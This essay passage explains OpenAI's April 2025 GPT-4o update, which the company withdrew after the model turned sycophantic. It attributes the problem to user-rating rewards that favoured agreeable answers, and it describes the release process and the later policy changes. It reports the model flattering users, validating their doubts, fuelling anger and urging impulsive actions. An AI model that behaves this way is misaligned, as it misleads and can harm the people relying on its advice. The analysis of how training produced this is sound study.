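On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The company began withdrawing the update within three days. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

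The update combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It thinks the user ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. It also suspects that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations contributed in some cases. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

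Lambert goes further and says the new signal overpowered the main ones, based on the intuition that reinforcement learning always improves whichever objective is easiest to move. That may be right, but OpenAI called its own account an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time. Users also rate a single answer about their own lives and may never discover that the advice was bad, while trained, paid raters compare two answers to somebody else's question, often with instructions to value accuracy.

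As far as anyone can tell, the reward model did not get its raters' preferences wrong. Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour also looked good, though none of them measured sycophancy.

OpenAI's expert testers spend time talking to each new model before release, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks", and they rely partly on taste. Several were concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and they had no numbers to support their concerns, while the existing numbers were favourable. OpenAI had only these impressions as grounds for holding back the update, and it released it, a decision it later called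 "the wrong call".

The testers could tell that something was worse without being able to say what, which is the situation reward models are supposed to help with. Their judgement was sounder than the measurements. One case can't show that such impressions are usually right, since nobody publishes a report when testers dislike a model and turn out to be mistaken. But in this case, the company found that its large amount of preference data could not replace the judgement of a few experienced people.

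### What developers still use and still check

Reward models trained on preferences are still used, but as one source of reward among several. In May 2025, OpenAI described using a mixture of rewards for answers that were correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its written principles and popular with users. It considered choosing the weights for these rewards a hard problem in itself. It didn't say which of the rewards came from models trained on comparisons.

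People in this process now decide which rewards to combine and then examine the finished model, instead of scoring each answer during training. In 2025, OpenAI examined its models by having experts talk with them, having specialists try to provoke harmful behaviour, running automated tests, and trialling the models with a small share of users. The safety tests that could stop a release mostly concerned malicious users, and a model's personality was not grounds for stopping one.

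After the withdrawal, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and planned a trial phase in which volunteers could comment on a model before its release. It also changed its policy so that testers' impressions of problems with honesty, reliability or personality could block a release, even if users in the trial preferred the new model.
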